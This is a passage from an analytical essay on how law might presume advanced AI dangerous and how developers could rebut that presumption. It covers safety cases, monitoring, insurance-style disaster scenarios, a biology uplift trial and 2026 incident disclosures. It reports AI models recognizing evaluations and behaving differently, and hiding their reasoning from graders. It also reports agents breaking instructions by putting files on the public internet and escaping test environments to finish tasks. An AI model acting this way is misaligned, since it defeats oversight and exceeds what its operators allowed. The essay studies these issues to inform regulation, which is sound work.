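Opponents of these proposals argue that requiring developers to prove safety amounts to banning advanced AI, because nobody knows what the proof would look like. A company can't estimate the risk of catastrophe by running repeated trials, and no established theory predicts what a new model will do. If the proof is required before training, the developer must also provide evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

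A developer with good evidence might also find nobody qualified to approve it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the current system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent". These groups were opposing a bill on AI auditors, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

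Some supporters reply that they want a ban, at least for now. Aguirre hopes that his liability rule will lead companies not to develop fully general AI until they can make it safe and controllable. He argues that waiting would do much less harm than a disaster, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". People who died in the meantime would never get those benefits, so the restriction would do more harm each year it lasted.

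This answer is coherent, but it defends a ban, so it has to show that a ban is justified. A legislature that accepts it should enact the ban openly, as Aguirre proposes for models above his computation limits, instead of offering a chance of rebuttal that it expects nobody to use.

Other supporters say they are not asking for certainty. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that governments should regulate the most advanced models as they regulate airplanes. In the passage that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, he proposes that qualified outsiders test models above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would block the release of any model that failed. Aviation authorities certify aircraft knowing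 that some will crash, so under this approach a developer would have to show that a model's risk is acceptable, not that it is zero.

Aviation shows that requiring proof of safety need not amount to a ban, but it does not show that AI developers could meet such a requirement today. Aircraft engineers can test an engine, measure how often its parts fail and learn from past crashes. An AI developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a virus, but has no comparable failure rate for a model that might resist human control. An acceptable-risk standard could therefore be workable for the first danger but a ban in practice for the second, so a law should probably treat them separately.

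The required level of confidence also has to match the harm. In 2023, an open letter signed by prominent AI researchers called for safety protocols to ensure that advanced systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. If that means 91 percent confidence, as in the earlier example of convicting the innocent, it would allow a 9 percent chance of catastrophe, so the standard may be less strict than it sounds. Later that year, a joint statement by scientists from China and several Western countries asked developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross certain red lines. That wording sets no level of confidence, so an official could approve every model or none.

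A law can reduce the timing problem by requiring different evidence at different stages. Before training, a developer can present a plan, results from smaller models and the conditions under which it would stop. Before release, it can present tests of the finished model. Aguirre's licensing scheme partly works this way, although he warns that once a company has built an expensive system, it will be under great pressure to use it. The regulator would therefore have to be willing to stop a project halfway, and it should say before training starts which results would lead it to do so.

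### Presuming that a developer was careful

Legislatures can also reward developers for accepting outside checks by presuming that they took reasonable care if they followed certain rules or obtained a certificate. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, gave companies this presumption in algorithmic discrimination cases if they had met the law's requirements. Such a presumption makes courts less likely to punish a careful developer but more likely to excuse a careless one.

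California came close to adopting the idea in Senate Bill 813. Under the bill's original version, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). If a certified product then injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defense rather than just a presumption, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

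The committee's analysis warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The certifying bodies would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one. The attorney general could have revoked a body's approval after a product it certified caused significant harm, but this would not have helped the first victims, because the defense depended on whether the product was certified when they were injured.

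The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that by May 2025 the bill's author had replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. This was a small reward, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and a presumption that the defendant was careful does not change that burden. It would have helped a developer mainly if judges or jurors gave the certificate extra weight, as judges do with the bail presumption after a defendant has rebutted it. It would not have helped under strict liability, where a developer can be liable regardless of how careful it was.

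The presumption was dropped from SB 813 before the bill became law. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a January document from the California Senate Rules Committee, no longer lists it among the bill's provisions, although an older note on court costs in the same document still mentions one. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that the auditors missed something.

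The law requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit, and it doesn't presume that advanced AI is dangerous or that a developer with a good audit was careful. It may still help answer the objection that nobody is qualified to judge a safety case, if the agency's criteria are strict enough to exclude auditors who approve whatever they are paid to examine.

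## What an AI developer can show about a catastrophe that has not happened

Even a strict auditor can only judge the evidence a developer provides. For a model that has never caused a catastrophe, the developer can offer tests of what the model can do, a structured argument that it is safe enough, or an estimate of how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. How much this evidence helps depends on the legal presumption it has to rebut. For example, good evidence that a model can't help someone make a biological virus does not rebut a presumption that it will break into other people's computers.

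### Four arguments for a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. Each one covers a system in a particular setting, so a developer that gives an approved chatbot access to the internet needs a new argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets the standard at "acceptably safe to deploy", but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

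*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of limiting the probability of catastrophe to below 0.1 percent during a fixed period of use. The length of the period matters, because a developer that just meets this limit in each of ten one-year periods runs a total risk of about 1 percent. The paper's limits would be lower for worse disasters, as they are under the error-cost formula.

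The developer starts by describing everything it plans to run, including the copies of the model, the software around them and the people who review their output. It then replaces the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen with a list of specific events that it claims will not happen, such as someone stealing the model. Finally, it argues that no part of the system, alone or combined with others, is likely to cause any of the listed events. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types.

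| Argument | What the developer must show | What it could rebut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without restrictions | A presumption that the model has a dangerous capability | Attackers may find a method that testers missed |
| Control | Neither the model nor its users can get around the safeguards | A presumption that using the model is dangerous | The safeguards may have an unknown gap |
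| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably will not | A presumption that a capable model will misbehave | The model may behave differently outside tests |
| Deference | A reliable AI adviser judges the model safe | Any of these, if the adviser is right | Someone must first show that the adviser is reliable |

To make an inability argument about viruses, a developer would hire a red team, people who think like attackers, to list the ways someone could use the model to produce a virus. The team then designs easier "proxy tasks", so that a model that fails them could not do the real ones. The developer trains the model on worked examples of these tasks and tests it again, because a model that fails without this training may only be declining to help. If the model still fails after training, it probably lacks the ability. The argument still assumes that the red team is about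 as inventive as real attackers and that nobody will make the model more capable after the test.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models improve, because developers can no longer argue that a sufficiently capable model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. They then lose the argument that is easiest to test, which is also their best argument under the EU AI Act because the Commission's guidelines do not count safeguards as evidence against systemic risk. Clymer and colleagues rated their example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models, and none received the top rating on all three.

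They also propose that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. This would correct a weakness of safety cases, which is that the company seeking approval writes them. The objector would have to point to a particular gap in the safety case, as a critic of the particle collider did by asking what would happen if black holes failed to evaporate.

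### OpenAI's proposals for training

Most proposals for safety cases concern the release of a model, but a model can also do damage during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

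The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can later alter. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. An outsider could check most of these measures without settling how probable a catastrophe is. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider set of protections for research, internal use and public release.

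OpenAI then proposed something close to a presumption of danger. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He did not say where the first limit should be, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company's leaders endorsed the idea eight days later and asked developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

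The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction. As the basic fact that triggers the presumption, perplexity has an advantage over the AI Act's count of computation because it measures the finished model. But perplexity scores are comparable only when everyone uses the same text and counts it in the same way, and good prediction is not itself dangerous. To rebut the presumption, a developer would show that it can monitor the model, which is easier than showing that no catastrophe will ever happen. OpenAI has a commercial interest in common limits, as it acknowledged when it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September.

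### Insurance estimates for imagined disasters

Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident at a nuclear plant from the failure rates of its parts. An analyst of advanced AI has no such rates and no complete list of possible accidents.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The U.S. government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive cesium and the wind direction. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack. For AI, one group would write equally specific disaster scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate each one's yearly probability and cost. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and start again with a new scenario.

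In one scenario, a terrorist asks an AI model for lethal molecules that are cheap to make, gets access to a laboratory and produces five vials of nerve agent. The terrorist spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. If underwriters put the annual probability at 1 in 10,000 and the loss at $20 billion, the expected loss is $2 million per year, whereas an estimate based only on past AI disasters would be zero.

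The story is probably more useful to a developer than the number, because each step is a claim that someone can test. If the model can't identify such molecules, or reliably refuses to, the disaster can't happen by this particular route, and the developer has rebutted a specific claim. Under this method, the writers also include a point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster, so a regulator can see what safeguard to require.

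The number is harder to defend because, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, there is no "reality check" until a disaster happens. Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but if the underwriters all share the same mistaken view of AI, repeating the exercise will not correct it. For the Atlanta bomb, insurers know what buildings cost and can calculate how cesium spreads, so the estimated loss has a factual basis even if the probability doesn't. For human extinction, underwriters would have no factual basis for either the loss or the probability.

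Carpenter and colleagues also consider the risk that the writers exaggerate. The main reason to keep writers and underwriters separate is that skeptical underwriters can assign an apocalyptic story a probability close to zero. But this works only if the underwriters become more skeptical as the claimed disaster grows. If they share the writers' fears, the exercise could push a regulator into an unnecessary ban, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the error. A harm is still hypothetical after an underwriter has estimated its probability, so the underwriter would have to explain how they reached the estimate.

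### The biology trial

Researchers can sometimes study one step toward a disaster in an experiment with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomized trial whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All could use the Internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

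The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

This trial does not prove that a developer's model is harmless, because so few people succeeded that it could have missed a large effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate to about 20 percent, three times the rate in the other group.

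To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the study, including two simpler ones, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

Whether this evidence is enough depends on who bears the burden of proof and what they have to prove. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at least a little, so a regulator who had to show *some* benefit by a preponderance of the evidence could win even though the trial found no significant difference. The published interval also implies a probability of roughly one in eight that AI more than doubled success. A developer who had to show by the same standard that AI did not more than double success would therefore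 win too, but would lose if the law required 99.9 percent confidence. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so both sides should treat these figures with some caution.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

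These models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so a law that presumed danger from test scores alone would have overstated how much they helped beginners in the lab. But the trial tested only beginners and models from mid-2025. A later model that produces correct DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles, so a developer can't use this result to rebut a presumption that the later model is dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an exercise at the research organization RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack and AI made little difference. They ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon.

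### Safeguards for capabilities that a company cannot rule out

Developers have had to decide what to do when their own tests are inconclusive. Many have published safety policies that list the capabilities they will test for and describe what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

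OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. The company sometimes acts before it has proof that a model has reached a level. Bloomberg Government reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025).

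On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical abilities in hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and left many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

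One of the new rules works like a small presumption of danger. When monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff can easily rebut the presumption by looking at what the model did, and a mistaken pause does little harm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. If the extra computation cost $200 million and the monitoring could prevent a $100 billion loss, it would be worth paying for if the probability of that loss was above about 1 in 500.

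A legislature should hesitate before copying the words "cannot rule out" into a statute. That standard suits a company choosing its own precautions, which it can drop when better evidence arrives. As the legal standard for a ban, it would create a presumption that no developer could rebut, because no test can rule out a capability completely. Courts should also avoid treating a company's precautions as an admission that its model is dangerous, because that would give companies a reason to take fewer.

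The practice also leaves out some of the harms people fear most. OpenAI's 2025 framework fully tracked only risks that were "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself qualified. A model's ability to copy itself or undermine its own safeguards did not yet qualify, and OpenAI listed both as subjects for research. Building safeguards around measurable risks is reasonable, but a developer that passes every tracked test has not shown that it can keep control of its model.

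### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is useful only if dangerous models fail it more often than safe ones. Suppose 10 percent of models of some type are dangerous and 95 percent of the safe ones pass. The table shows how a model's test result changes the probability that it is dangerous.

| Share of dangerous models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
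|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

If only a tenth of dangerous models pass a test, a good result reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If nine-tenths pass, the same result reduces it only to 9.5 percent, even though the developer has done the same work and has the same certificate.

Dangerous models might often pass tests if they can tell when they are being tested and behave well for that reason. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". Studies since 2025 have generally found that leading models can distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, though not perfectly, and some models have written in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognize tests, because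 a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognize that they are being tested and set levels at which that rate would block further work. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score the model. A model that lost points for its reasoning could learn to make the reasoning look more innocent while behaving just as badly.

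A model that recognizes a test is not necessarily deceptive, since a safe model might recognize the test and behave as it always does. A developer could check whether recognition changes the model's behavior by running the same task in an obvious test and in a setting that closely imitates real use. If the model broke the rules equally often in both, recognition would be less of a concern, though the model might have recognized the realistic version as a test too. Running many similar tests adds little, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest.

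The problem is worst for trustworthiness arguments, which rely on good behavior during tests. Clymer and colleagues thought that showing a model was not just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would probably require fundamental research advances. The problem affects inability arguments less if developers train the model to do its best at the dangerous task. In a control argument, developers assume that the model is already trying to get past the safeguards, so its honesty doesn't matter. But the people attacking the safeguards in the test must be as resourceful as the model.

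For these reasons, a regulator may give little weight to a passed safety test. But a regulator who treats both a pass and a failure as signs of danger repeats the error of General DeWitt, who took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans in early 1942 as a sign that sabotage was coming.

### Are predictions of doom unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse people who predict human extinction from AI of making claims that no evidence could refute. They respond mainly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and complain that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, and their essay opens by acknowledging critics who think their work will destroy the world. Their business depends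 on AI continuing to advance, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't make them false.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet people use contraception. On their view, an AI trained to be helpful may likewise pursue something else. Mechanize's founders answer that training adjusts a model's internal numbers directly, which gives developers far finer control over a model than natural selection has over genes. They think the strange behavior of current models looks more like human failings than alien goals, and they point out that developers have made each generation of models safer by trial and error.

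Defenders of the book reply that trial and error works only while people survive the errors. Developers would get no second try with the first AI capable of overpowering humanity, so success with weaker models does not show that they would get that one right. This point is serious, but it makes the prediction hard to test. People who cite today's misbehaving agents as a warning are treating weak models as evidence about strong ones, so they also have to count well-behaved agents as some evidence of safety, though the two need not carry equal weight.

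Another reply is that whether a prediction can be tested depends on the alternative it is compared with. Two people may both expect machines that outperform humans at everything by 2040 and disagree only about whether the machines will then kill everyone. Because they predict the same events until then, no earlier observation can show which of them is right. This is true of those two people, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any observation. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to counting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments do count, as they did for the particle collider, but the collider's defenders could check theirs against observations of old stars.

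Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares estimates of the probability of doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six. Anyone could check his figure against the same parish records. Nobody can check a probability of extinction this way, but people who fear extinction can still make testable predictions about the steps that would lead to it. For example, they could predict that more capable models will evade monitoring more often, or that misbehavior that training seems to have removed will return in real use. Pachocki has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, potentially faster than researchers learn to monitor it. His wording is cautious, but his warning should lose some force if monitoring keeps pace for several years.

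A legislature that wants to base a presumption on such fears could ask its expert witnesses for predictions of this kind. If a witness cannot name any result that would change her mind, she has not made a claim that the developer could rebut.

### What the 2026 break-ins establish

Some of the feared steps have now happened. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing unintended behavior by its models, along with six incidents it had not previously reported. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes several of them. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. In April 2026, agents instructed to use only local files had trouble sharing them,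 and one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents months after they happened.

Unauthorized action by AI agents is therefore an observed harm rather than a hypothetical one. The incidents also refute some safety claims. For example, a single escape disproves a developer's claim that its agents can't leave their test environment, while supporting that claim takes a very long clean record, as the rule of three shows.

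The six cases are weaker evidence about how often agents misbehave, because they don't show how many times agents ran without incident. The companies also chose what to look for and what to publish, so the true number of cases could be much higher.

How much the break-ins should increase fear of extinction depends on how much more likely they were if advanced AI will escape human control than if it won't. Someone might give that theory a 5 percent probability. If she thought the break-ins had an 80 percent chance of happening if the theory was right and a 40 percent chance if it was wrong, her estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. If she thought they were equally likely either way, it should stay at 5 percent. In the two cases described above, the agents broke the rules to finish a task people had given them. This shows that an agent can do harm without wanting to, but someone who thinks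 the problem is ordinary and fixable would also expect it.

Several steps toward extinction have not been observed. The agents left their test environments and entered other people's systems, but they did not kill anyone, and people could still stop them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its leading models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. If an AI successfully resisted such a pause and had the means to kill billions of people, that would be a different kind of event, and the 2026 record doesn't show how likely it is.

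A legislature could now reasonably presume that a capable agent with access to tools may break into other systems unless its developer shows adequate containment. The legislature could rely on actual cases, as Congress did when it counted defendants who had jumped bail. The developer could rebut the presumption with the results of attacks on its own safeguards, monitoring records and independent tests. The same cases would be a poor basis for presuming that the agent will cause human extinction.

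OpenAI has said that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine, but the companies now hold most of that evidence. A developer that relies on a clean record should therefore have to show that it would have noticed and reported a break-in.
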